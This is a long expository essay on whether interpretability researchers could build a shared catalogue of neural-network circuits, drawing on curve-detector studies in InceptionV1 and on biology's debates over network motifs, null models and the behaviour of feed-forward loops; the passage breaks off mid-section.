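# Is there a reusable catalogue of circuits shared across neural networks?

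## What a shared catalogue of circuits would be

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of a trained neural network, and the connections between them, to work out how it computes its answers. They have described a number of circuits, which are small pieces of a network that carry out a recognisable computation. The work is slow; one team expected a group of ten units in an image classifier to take a week, and it took months. If separately trained networks form the same circuits, researchers could describe each circuit once in a shared catalogue, and anyone examining a new network could look it up there.

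Biologists had a similar hope for network motifs, small wiring patterns that occur in gene networks far more often than expected by chance. In both fields, the hope depends on three easily confused questions: whether a pattern recurs across networks, whether it does the same job wherever it recurs, and whether people learn anything new about a network by finding the pattern there. A pattern can recur everywhere but do a different job each time. Even if it always does the same job, finding it may not help someone examining a new model.

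### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a graph of simple units, arranged in layers and joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by the connection weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it passes the sum on only if the sum is positive. A unit excites another through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what any single unit will respond to.

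A well-studied example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers, 3b, contains ten units that respond to curved lines. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Curve Detectors* that each unit prefers curves of one orientation and responds less and less as the curve rotates away from it. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference. "A curve at this orientation" is a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A feature is usually represented as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the outputs of all its units on a given input). Here the direction coincides with a single unit.

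A circuit is a subgraph of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. It consists of features or components and the connections between them. For example, the curve detectors in layer 3b take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. Where the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself, so the later detector responds when the earlier one finds a short matching piece at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by setting a network's weights by hand, and the resulting curve detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

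Another way to test such an account is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. If the account is right, silencing the early curve detectors should make the later ones respond much less to curves.

Many units resist so clean a description. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For such cases researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x as

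x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, which for most features on most inputs is zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the same layer and found curve detectors at orientations where no single unit responded. Gorton also took a unit that responds to curves in two quite different orientations and split it mainly into two ordinary curve features. A leftover "double curve" feature shrank as the training penalty on active features went up. So the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 depends partly on the instrument, which is awkward for anyone compiling an inventory.

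An attribution graph records which features influenced which others while a model processed one prompt. For curve detectors, there is a one-layer version. The input to a 3b unit is a weighted sum, so multiplying each earlier activation by its weight gives that activation's contribution. Many of the images that most activate one of the curve units show clocks, and a researcher can use this calculation to check that the unit is responding to the curve in the picture. In language models, the graph runs through many layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces part of the model with an approximation built from sparse features. The graph may therefore cover only part of what the model does.

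A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. Models that differ only in seed are replicates of one experiment, so they are the models in which a circuit is most likely to recur. Finding the same circuit in all of them is weak evidence that models with a different design or different training data also have it.

### Three claims and a "periodic table"

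The best-known statement of the hope for a catalogue is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers then at OpenAI. It makes three claims, all labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Whether a shared catalogue is possible depends on this third claim.

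Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had little support for this claim: "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine detail and blur, in four well-known image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen a couple of these low-level features in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would characterise several features and show that those same features form in many models, not just features that respond to similar pictures. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, could fire on much the same pictures. Researchers would then find the same features over several layers of each model and show that the same weights connect them. Early vision is also a favourable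 place to look, because researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image model learns much the same edge filters every time. Olah and colleagues left open whether the low-level features they had found were the exception or the rule.

How researchers should study neural networks depends on how far universality holds. If it held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers observe and catalogue across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. If it were partly true, some lessons would transfer between models, and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

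Sawant and Krejčí (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure", since each network could have its own procedure for the same task. Olah and colleagues thought it would not be fatal to circuits research if universality were false, which seems more reasonable. A correct account of one widely used model is worth having even if no other model shares its circuits, though researchers would lose the labour saved by reusing findings across models.

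### A word borrowed from biology

*Zoom In* also brought the word "motif" into interpretability. It borrowed the term from systems biology, along with the promise that understanding one motif helps researchers understand every graph where it occurs, but it changed the definition. In biology, a network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomised versions of it. The randomised versions are the null model, which shows how often the pattern would occur by chance. *Zoom In*'s glossary defines a circuit motif as a recurring abstract pattern found in circuits.

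"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives three examples of motifs, or patterns that recur across circuits. In equivariance, a layer contains rotated or mirrored copies of one feature, and the weights rotate with them, as in the curve detectors. In "unioning over cases", the network handles two cases separately and then merges them. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later units that respond to both. In superposition, the network spreads a feature over units that mainly do something else. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, and in the next it spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs.

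The team recognised these patterns by inspection, after long study of the network. They reported no count of how often each one occurs and no null model. Two of the three would be hard to count, because equivariance is a relation between copies of a circuit and superposition is a fact about where the network stores a feature, so neither is a fixed set of nodes and arrows. Unioning over cases is closer to a motif in the biologists' sense, because one can draw it. The patterns may still be real and useful, but they lack the statistical support that motifs have in biology.

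### When are two circuits the same?

Whether a circuit recurs across networks depends on what counts as the same circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" between components of different models: function, position, development (when in training a component forms), relations to other components, and configuration (the region or shape it occupies in weight or activation space). These axes overlap with five ordinary senses of "the same circuit".

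| Two circuits share | What has to agree | Nearest axis in Trott |
|---|---|---|
| a wiring pattern | which parts act on which, and whether they excite or inhibit | relational |
| an algorithm | the steps of the computation, however each network encodes them | none directly |
| features | the properties of the input that the parts represent | configurational, in part |
| a position | the layer, or the depth as a share of the whole network | positional |
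| a causal role | what the model's behaviour loses without the circuit | functional |

A circuit's wiring alone is weak evidence of its function. In the curve circuit, early detectors excite later detectors of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. In the dog circuit, left-facing units excite left-facing units in the next layer and inhibit right-facing ones. Both circuits contain two nodes that each act on the same two targets, a pattern biologists call a bi-fan, with the same arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory connections.

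Networks can also behave alike but use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list first and two that count, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. To compare two networks, they copied one, altered parts of the copy that do not matter to its computation, and tested whether the original's internal representations resembled the copy's more than the other network's. The score was close to 1 when they could detect no difference. On this measure, two networks can have partly similar algorithms. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01.

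Position is the least reliable sense in which models can share a circuit. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token's place in the text to another's. The heads in a layer all read the same input, and the layer adds their outputs together, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping all the weights of head 3 with those of head 7 would change the numbering but not what the model computes. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent numberings, and training favours none of them. Head 3 of layer 3 therefore can't be expected to do the same job in two models. The layer number is a little more informative, since each layer works on what the earlier layers have produced.

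Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four small models from the Pythia family, each trained with nine random seeds. These heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. In the smallest model, they were sometimes in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth, and agreement on the layer was low across model sizes. The study measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

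Two transformers can represent the same features along different directions. The components of a transformer communicate through a shared running vector, the residual stream, and no operation singles out its individual axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting every component to match leaves the computation unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a 2026 paper, therefore counts two models trained from different random seeds as having the same features when some rotation aligns their directions. In InceptionV1, by contrast, each unit applies its own cut-off at zero, which fixes the axes. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly in different encodings, and strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. They find more support for the weak version.

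The remaining axis is causal role, which Trott regards as probably the only strictly necessary one. Evidence for it comes from interventions such as ablation, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of this evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An ablation shows that the intervention changed a particular measure of behaviour on the inputs tested, but not that the circuit is the only possible source of the behaviour or that the effect will hold on other kinds of input.

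### What an entry has to contain

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from biology called MIAME, a standard that lists the minimum a laboratory must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. Interpretability has no accepted equivalent, though some of the software for one exists. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) stores the output of thirteen circuit-discovery methods in one common file format and connects it to six diagnostics and to matched baselines. A stored circuit lists parts of one model, but a catalogue entry has to work on models that nobody has examined yet. For that, it needs at least the following.

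- A statement of what the circuit does, precise enough to be wrong. Joshi and colleagues ask that a claim name the quantity it is about, the interventions behind it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot rule out.
- A rule for recognising the circuit in a new model. The rule cannot mention head numbers or raw directions, for the reasons above. For curve detectors it could be: show the model drawn curves at every orientation, and keep any unit or feature whose response peaks at one orientation and fades as the curve turns. The same search has to come up empty, or nearly so, in an untrained network.
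- A test of the match by intervention, with a comparison. Barez and colleagues define necessity as 1 minus the ratio of the model's score after ablation to its normal score. Suppose ablating a circuit cuts a score from 0.90 to 0.30. Necessity is then 0.67, which sounds impressive until one learns that ablating the same number of random components cuts it to 0.36, for a necessity of 0.60. They also ask for sufficiency (how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left running) and specificity (how far other behaviours stay intact). Circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so an entry should give figures and not a tick.
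- A record of every model searched, including the failures, with its seed, architecture and training data. Without the failures nobody can work out how often the circuit recurs.
- A prediction about the new model that goes beyond the recognition rule. If one finds curve detectors by their responses, the entry can predict the weights that feed them, and the prediction can fail. If the rule already inspects the weights, finding the circuit reveals nothing new about them.

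Curve detectors would make a good but incomplete first entry. Researchers have described in detail what they do, and anyone can look for them in another image model by showing it drawn curves. However, *Zoom In* supports the claim that they recur only with examples from named models. It reports no search of untrained networks for comparison and no ablations matched across models.

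## How biologists counted wiring patterns, and what they compared the counts with

A 2002 map of gene regulation in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* contains 40 feed-forward loops. In a feed-forward loop, X acts on Z both directly and through Y. Whether 40 is a lot depends on how many such loops a comparable network would contain by chance, and biologists have disagreed for more than twenty years about which networks are comparable.

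### Counting and rewiring

Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, set out the method that most later studies follow. They drew each system as a graph with arrows. In a gene network, each node is a gene, and an arrow runs from one gene to another if the first gene's protein controls how strongly the cell expresses the second. In the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, each node is a neuron, and an arrow stands for a connection of at least five synapses.

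The method starts from a list of possible patterns. Three connected nodes can form 13 of them. If a "mutual pair" means two nodes that act on each other, the 13 are:

| Arrows | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | one node acts on two others (a fork); two nodes act on one; a chain, X → Y → Z |
| 3 | the feed-forward loop; the feedback loop, X → Y → Z → X; a mutual pair, one of which acts on a third node; a mutual pair and a third node that acts on one of them |
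| 4 | two mutual pairs that share a node; a mutual pair that both act on a third node; a third node that acts on both members of a mutual pair; a third node that acts on one member while the other acts on it |
| 5 | all three pairs connected, two of them mutual |
| 6 | all three pairs mutual |

A program sorts every connected set of three nodes in the network into one of these patterns. Each set counts once, under the pattern that includes all the arrows among its nodes, so a feed-forward loop does not also count as a chain.

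The program then makes random networks for comparison. It picks two arrows, say A → B and C → D, and swaps their ends to give A → D and C → B, unless one of those arrows already exists. Every node keeps the number of arrows leaving it (its out-degree) and the number reaching it (its in-degree), but its partners change. Mutual pairs swap only with other mutual pairs, so each node keeps its number of those as well. After many swaps, little remains of the original wiring except the degrees. Milo and colleagues generally made 1,000 rewired networks for each real one and counted the patterns in all of them. The Z-score expresses the difference in standard deviations:

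Z = (count in the real network − mean count in the rewired networks) / standard deviation of the rewired counts

Milo and colleagues treated Z as a qualitative measure and used three other criteria to decide what was a motif. First, fewer than 1% of the rewired networks could contain the pattern as often as the real network did. Second, the pattern had to occur at least four times with separate sets of nodes. This excluded one pattern in the worm, in which a neuron acts on both members of a mutual pair, because too many of its copies shared neurons, although the pattern was significantly common. Third, the pattern's count had to exceed the rewired average by more than 10%, because some common patterns vary so little between rewired networks that even a slight excess gives a large Z.

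For the 199 patterns of four nodes, they added a stricter control, since a four-node pattern can look common merely because it contains a common three-node one. They kept swapping arrows until the rewired network had the same counts of all 13 three-node patterns as the real one. The program measures the remaining mismatch as

E = Σ |Vreal − Vrand| / (Vreal + Vrand)

where V is the count of a pattern and the sum runs over the 13 patterns. It accepts every swap that lowers E. It accepts a swap that raises E by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), so that the search doesn't get stuck, and lowers T slowly until E reaches zero.

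Under these rules, the two gene networks, from *E. coli* and yeast, shared two motifs: the feed-forward loop and the bi-fan (two nodes with the same two targets). *E. coli* had 203 bi-fans, compared with 47 ± 12 in the rewired networks, and yeast had 1,812, compared with 300 ± 40. The worm's neurons had both motifs and a third, the bi-parallel, in which one node acts on two others that both act on a fourth. The worm had 227 bi-parallels, compared with 35 ± 10 in the rewired networks.

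### Two null models for one bacterium

How surprising a count is depends heavily on what the null model holds fixed. Suppose someone scatters the 519 arrows of the *E. coli* network uniformly at random among its 424 nodes. There are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z in order. A feed-forward loop needs three particular arrows, and each is present with a probability of about 519/424². The expected number of loops is therefore

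424³ × (519/424²)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

Itzkovitz and Alon, in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, give the same formula as ⟨k⟩³, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of arrows leaving a node. Applying it to all three networks and setting the results beside the counts from Milo and colleagues gives this comparison for the feed-forward loop:

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Loops found | Expected, arrows placed uniformly | Expected, degrees preserved | Z, degrees preserved |
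|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 1.8 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 3.6 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 8.2 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |

*E. coli* has 22 times as many loops as expected under the uniform null. If the random counts follow a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events often do, their standard deviation is about 1.4 and Z is about 28. Under the null that preserves degrees, *E. coli* has less than six times as many loops as expected, and Z is 10.

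The difference comes from hubs, which are genes with many targets. A gene with ten targets has 45 pairs of targets, while ten genes with one target each have none. An arrow between the two members of any pair completes a feed-forward loop. Real networks have hubs, so they would contain many of these loops even if their arrows were otherwise random.

This is clearest in the worm. Uniform placement predicts about 8 loops and the degrees alone predict 90, so the fact that some neurons have many connections explains most of the 125 loops. The actual count is about 39% higher than the degrees predict. That excess passed the test, but the result is much weaker than the one for either gene network.

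A null model can also be too weak to be useful. *Stability from Structure*, a study of metabolic networks, tried uniform random placement and got many infinite scores, because patterns that never appeared in the random networks had a standard deviation of zero. It concluded that the resulting claims of enrichment were doubtful. Preserving degrees avoids much of this problem, but it is still a choice to take the hubs as given and test only the wiring they don't explain.

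### From motifs to classes of networks

Milo and colleagues also applied the method to seven food webs and to links between web pages. The feed-forward loop was under-represented in the food webs, all of which shared the bi-parallel motif. The web links had a different set of motifs. They suggested that networks of genes and networks of neurons shared motifs because both carry information from sensors to effectors, whereas food webs carry energy. The feed-forward loop, for instance, might filter out brief inputs. They concluded that "motifs may thus define universal classes of networks."

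Electronic chips gave the best evidence that motifs are related to function, because engineers know what each chip is for. Five chips that perform forward logic had between 211 and 612 feed-forward loops each, while the rewired versions averaged no more than 10. Three digital fractional multipliers had an excess of three-node feedback loops instead. The motifs therefore separated the chips by function, but the sample was only eight chips in two classes.

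Z is a poor guide to the strength of such a result. In a uniformly random network, the expected number of feed-forward loops depends only on ⟨k⟩ and stays the same as the network grows. In real networks, the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, so larger networks tend to have larger Z-scores. One chip with 23,843 nodes had a Z of 400, forty times that of *E. coli*, but this does not make the feed-forward loop forty times as important in the chip.

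Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, dealt with size by comparing profiles instead of single scores. They computed Z for each small pattern and scaled the whole list to length one:

SPᵢ = Zᵢ / √(Σ Zⱼ²)

The team found very similar profiles in networks that had seemed unrelated, and grouped the networks into several "superfamilies". One included the gene networks of microorganisms, and another included protein signalling networks, the gene networks that control development, and the wiring of neurons. This suggests that a few kinds of local structure recur in very different systems, which is close to what a universal catalogue would need. But a profile measures how a network differs from its rewired versions. Two networks can therefore share a profile because rewiring destroys the same feature in both, even if that feature has nothing to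 do with function, such as the tendency of neighbours to connect.

### Motifs without selection

In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected to both papers on the grounds that rejecting a null model is evidence only against that particular null model. Researchers had taken the rejection as evidence that selection favoured the motifs. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built networks in which selection played no part to show how that inference could fail.

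Their first case was the worm, whose neurons are more likely to connect if they lie close together. Swapping arrows at random removes this effect of distance. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell off with distance along a bell curve. This rule doesn't favour any pattern. They then compared the network with 2,000 rewired versions, as the standard method requires. The three motifs reported for the worm, the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, were all over-represented, with Z-scores above 2.

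Their second case was preferential attachment, a growth rule under which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Some researchers had proposed it as the origin of hubs in biological networks. When every arrow ran from the older node to the newer one, the feed-forward loop was always significantly over-represented. When the arrows pointed in random directions, it was significantly under-represented. A biologist who followed the usual reasoning would have concluded that evolution favoured the loop in one network and disfavoured it in the other. The difference probably arises partly because arrows that run only from older to newer nodes can't form a cycle, so every triangle must be a feed-forward loop.

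They were harsher about food webs, arguing that ecologists learn very little from rejecting the hypothesis that feeding relationships are random, because everyone already knows they are not.

The objection to inferring selection from Z-scores seems correct, but it is less clear how much of each result it explains. A Z-score above 2 on a grid does not account for the worm's Z-score of 20 for the bi-parallel pattern. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues did not set out to model the worm realistically, although their grid reproduced its profile of three-node patterns better than they had expected. They also said that a null model based on distance would be unsuitable for gene networks, so the clustering argument applies mainly to the worm, where the excess of feed-forward loops was already small. The warning about growth rules is the relevant one for *E. coli* and yeast.

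### What geometry predicts

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, also calculated how distance alone affects the pattern counts. They noted that the researchers who mapped the worm's nervous system had suspected that its many triangles might simply reflect dense local wiring.

Their model places N nodes on a lattice in d dimensions and connects them at random over a typical range R. A neighbourhood then contains about R^d nodes and behaves like a small random network, with a number of feed-forward loops in proportion to ⟨k⟩³. There are about N/R^d such neighbourhoods. The whole network therefore has a number of loops in proportion to

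N⟨k⟩³ / R^d

whereas a rewired version has about ⟨k⟩³. The excess grows with the size of the network. The same holds for nearly every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes, so in a large enough network geometry alone turns almost all of them into motifs. On the general point, this supports the critics.

Itzkovitz and Alon defended the biological motifs by arguing that geometry predicts an excess of too many patterns, while most real networks have an excess of only some of them. Geometry also predicts fixed ratios between patterns. The three arrows of a triangle can point in eight combinations of directions, of which two form a feedback loop and six form a feed-forward loop. There should therefore be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, whatever the range of the connections or the number of dimensions. The worm's full wiring has about 22 feed-forward loops for every feedback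 loop.

A directional bias could explain that, because cycles become rare if arrows tend to run one way, for example from sensory neurons in the head towards motor neurons. Itzkovitz and Alon added such a bias to the model, and several of its ratios then resembled those of the worm's full wiring. For one pair of four-node patterns, the strongly biased model predicts a ratio of 0.8 to 1, and the full wiring has 0.84 to 1. The motifs were first reported in a version of the network that includes only connections of five or more synapses, and there the ratio is 0.08 to 1. This comparison is more informative than the one with feedback loops, because the two patterns require the same node degrees, so hubs cannot account for the difference.

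So distance and direction together do not reproduce the network of strong connections. Itzkovitz and Alon inferred that additional constraints related to biological function were at work. Ruling out this null model narrows the possible explanations, but it doesn't establish selection as the cause, because a developmental rule left out of the model could also produce the mismatch.

### Problems in the statistics

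In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor, Brand and colleagues (2020) asked whether the usual calculations are sound even if one accepts the null model, including its choice of what the rewired networks should preserve.

There are more than 1.5 million possible patterns of six nodes, so if researchers test them all, one or two should reach a p-value of one in a million by chance. To pick out real motifs, they need to distinguish a p-value of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁰, and observing the smaller value directly would take around 10 billion rewired networks. Researchers usually make a few hundred or a few thousand, then assume that the counts follow a normal distribution and calculate the p-value from the Z-score.

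Fodor and colleagues built networks whose counts follow other distributions, including some with several separate peaks. They also found strongly non-normal counts in bacterial gene networks. A published study of fruit-fly proteins had reported a Z-score of 2,011.9, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹ under a normal distribution. But only a finite number of networks share a given set of degrees, and the real network is one of them, so the p-value cannot be arbitrarily small. Fodor and colleagues put a crude lower limit of 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸ on the p-value for the fruit-fly network, which is more than 858,000 orders of magnitude above the value from the normal distribution.

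They also ran the swapping procedure four times on one *E. coli* network, generating 10,000 rewired networks each time. The estimated p-value for the same pattern ranged from 0.011 to 10⁻²⁹. Each rewired network is only a few rounds of swaps away from the one before, so a run can stay among similar networks for a long time, and its 10,000 samples may contain far less information than 10,000 independent ones.

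Neither problem clearly overturns the findings of 2002. Milo and colleagues took their 1% cut-off directly from the rewired networks, so they didn't need to assume a normal distribution. Their supplementary methods also describe a second algorithm that builds each random network from an empty table instead of swapping arrows. It gave the same pattern statistics. The criticism is a bigger problem for later studies that search for large patterns and rely on extreme Z-scores. It also raises doubts about how informative the label "motif" is, since Fodor and colleagues cite a study of human cells in which 12 of the 13 three-node patterns counted as motifs.

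Another problem is that researchers test patterns one at a time, as if the counts were independent. In rewired versions of the *E. coli* network, Fodor and colleagues found a correlation of −0.999 between the number of feed-forward loops and the number of forks. They showed that such correlations can occur even with perfectly uniform sampling, although some earlier work had attributed them to the rewiring algorithm.

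This one follows from simple arithmetic. If each node's number of outgoing arrows is fixed, so is the number of pairs of arrows that leave the same node. When no two nodes point at each other, each such pair belongs to either a fork or a feed-forward loop, so each additional feed-forward loop means one fewer fork. Similar arithmetic links the number of feed-forward loops to the number of patterns in which two nodes act on one and, if there are no feedback loops, to the number of chains.

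This weakens the case for the superfamily of microbial gene networks. The *E. coli* map from 2002 has no mutual pairs and no feedback loops, and the yeast map has a single mutual pair. Any two networks like these that both have more feed-forward loops than expected will have almost identical profiles, strongly positive for the loop and about equally negative for the three patterns with two arrows. Their similarity across the 13 patterns therefore mostly reflects their shared excess of feed-forward loops.

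The result can also depend on whether a program reports a pattern's frequency or its concentration, which is its share of all connected patterns of the same size. Fodor and colleagues constructed a network in which one pattern can be over-represented by frequency only if it is under-represented by concentration. As a partial fix, they proposed "anchored motifs", in which a researcher marks one position in the pattern as the anchor and counts the pattern separately for each node that can occupy that position. For three-node patterns and a simple null model, these smaller counts have well-understood distributions, so researchers can calculate p-values without assuming a normal distribution.

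### Testing several patterns at once

A different approach is to fit a statistical model to the whole network. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, cite work by Beber and colleagues (2012) among the evidence that the choice of null model is critical to whether over-represented patterns are also the ones that evolution preserves. Their own method doesn't compare one pattern at a time with rewired networks. It gives each possible network x the probability

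Pr(x) = (1/κ) exp(Σ θ_A z_A(x))

Here z_A(x) measures how much of structure A the network contains, θ_A is a weight researchers estimate from the data, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The same model can include hubs, chains and triangles. A weight clearly above zero means the network has more of that structure than expected from the rest of the model.

For the feed-forward loop, Stivala and Lomi estimated a weight of 2.89 in *E. coli* (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 4.97) and 2.30 in yeast (0.48 to 4.11). Both weights are positive, which means that if X acts on Y and Y acts on Z, a direct arrow from X to Z is more likely than expected from the degrees and the number of chains. But this evidence is weaker than the original Z-scores of 10 and 14. In a version of the yeast model that allowed mutual pairs, the lower limit of the interval was 0.04.

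The bi-fan was also more common than expected, by a stricter test. Stivala and Lomi left it out of their model, simulated 100 networks from each fitted model, and found far fewer bi-fans in them than in the real *E. coli* and yeast networks. The simulated networks had realistic numbers of hubs, chains and feed-forward loops, so none of those can explain the excess.

The absence of the feedback loop from gene networks seems to follow from the rest of their structure, though some biologists had suggested that gene networks avoid the loop. These models had no term that discouraged it, yet networks simulated from them hardly ever contained one either.

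Stivala and Lomi also tested the clustering objection on a map of human protein interactions. Proteins in the same part of a cell are more likely to interact, which could by itself produce triangles in the map. Adding a term for shared location to their model confirmed that such proteins interact more often, but barely changed the weight for triangles, from 1.70 to 1.69. They had locations for only 53% of the proteins, so the control was incomplete.

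The method models how single arrows form, so a positive weight shows a tendency to close triangles, which is not quite a test of the motif itself. The yeast model fitted badly at the usual settings, so the researchers adjusted them by trial and error. They could not fit any model with triangles to the nervous system of the male worm, which has 579 nodes and 5,246 arrows. The method therefore can't be used to recheck the worm result, where the original excess was smallest and the spatial objection strongest.

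### Adding signs to the worm's wiring

In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) labelled each of 3,638 connections between the worm's neurons as excitatory, inhibitory or unknown. They predicted the labels from the chemical messenger that one neuron releases and the receptors that the other carries. Two circuits with the same wiring may do very different things if a connection excites in one and inhibits in the other. With these labels, the 13 patterns become 710.

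Their null model keeps the wiring fixed, shuffles the neurotransmitters among the neurons, and then recalculates each connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the receptors. This tests whether the signs are arranged independently of the wiring. It cannot test whether the worm has more feed-forward loops than expected by chance, because every shuffled network has the same number as the worm.

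Against this null, 38 signed patterns were over-represented and 9 were under-represented. A simpler null, which shuffled the signs directly among the connections, raised these counts to 147 and 148. Direct shuffling can give a neuron an inhibitory input when its receptors allow only excitation. The shuffled networks therefore include some that could not occur in a worm, which makes more of the real patterns look over- or under-represented by comparison. In a second analysis, which also counted patterns embedded in larger ones, two patterns were over-represented against the first null but under-represented against the second.

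Almost every pattern that was significant under the first null in the main analysis remained so under the second, and more than 80% of the over-represented patterns withstood random changes to 10% of the signs. The best-known candidate, the feed-forward loop in which all three connections are excitatory, did not withstand them. It had a Z of 3.09, but its count fell significantly when the team made those changes. Szilagyi and colleagues advise against treating it as a core feature of the worm's nervous system. The signs of 1,530 connections, 42% of the total, were also unknown, so better data could still change the list.

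### The remedy the critics proposed

Even a more elaborate null model can leave out some other cause. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested a way around this in a note at the end of their 2004 comment. Once biologists had networks from enough organisms, which they did not yet have, they could take one function, such as the control of a particular protein, and check whether the same motif governs it in diverse species. If it did, that would be stronger evidence for selection than a count within one network.

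Researchers can easily make this kind of comparison with artificial networks, at least small ones, by training hundreds of them on a chosen task and looking for the same circuit in each. Finding the same circuit repeatedly would still not show why it recurs. Preferential attachment with arrows from old nodes to new ones produces an excess of feed-forward loops every time, and networks that share a design and a training method could repeat a pattern for a similar reason. Researchers can check for this by changing the task while keeping the design and training method the same, or by examining the network before training.

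## What the biological patterns do, and whether evolution keeps them

To find out what a wiring pattern does, biologists have to predict how its genes should behave over time and then measure them in living cells. Counting how often the pattern occurs is not enough, however good the null model is. Biologists have tested a few versions of the feed-forward loop most thoroughly, and the measurements matched the predictions. It is much less clear how far these results extend to other loops with the same three arrows, or whether these behaviours are the reason such loops are common.

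### A loop that delays switching on

Suppose X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. This loop is coherent, meaning the direct path from X to Z and the indirect path through Y have the same effect. Suppose also that the cell expresses Z only when X and Y are both active (an AND gate).

When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y. It produces Y at a constant rate and loses it at a rate α in proportion to the amount present, through breakdown and dilution. The amount of Y therefore climbs quickly at first and then levels off:

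Y(t) = Y_st(1 − e^(−αt))

Here Y_st is the steady level, at which production and loss balance. Z's gene switches on when Y reaches a threshold K. Setting Y(t) equal to K and solving for the time gives the delay:

T_on = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

If half of the Y protein disappears every 30 minutes, α is ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023 per minute. With a threshold at half the steady level, production of Z starts exactly 30 minutes after the signal begins. A 20-minute pulse raises Y to only 37% of its steady level, so the cell makes no Z. When a longer signal ends, X becomes inactive and production of Z stops immediately, however much Y is left, so the loop delays only switching on.

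The length of the delay depends on quantities that a wiring diagram leaves out. With the same 30-minute half-life, it varies as follows:

| K / Y_st | Delay before Z switches on | Effect of a 20-minute pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes of Z production |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | none |
| 0.9 | 100 minutes | none |
| 1 or more | Z never switches on | none |

The cell's response to a pulse also depends on recent pulses. Suppose two identical 20-minute pulses arrive five minutes apart and the threshold is half of Y's steady level. Y reaches only 37% of its steady level by the end of the first pulse, so the cell doesn't respond. Y then falls to 33% in the gap and crosses the threshold about 13 minutes into the second pulse, and the cell responds.

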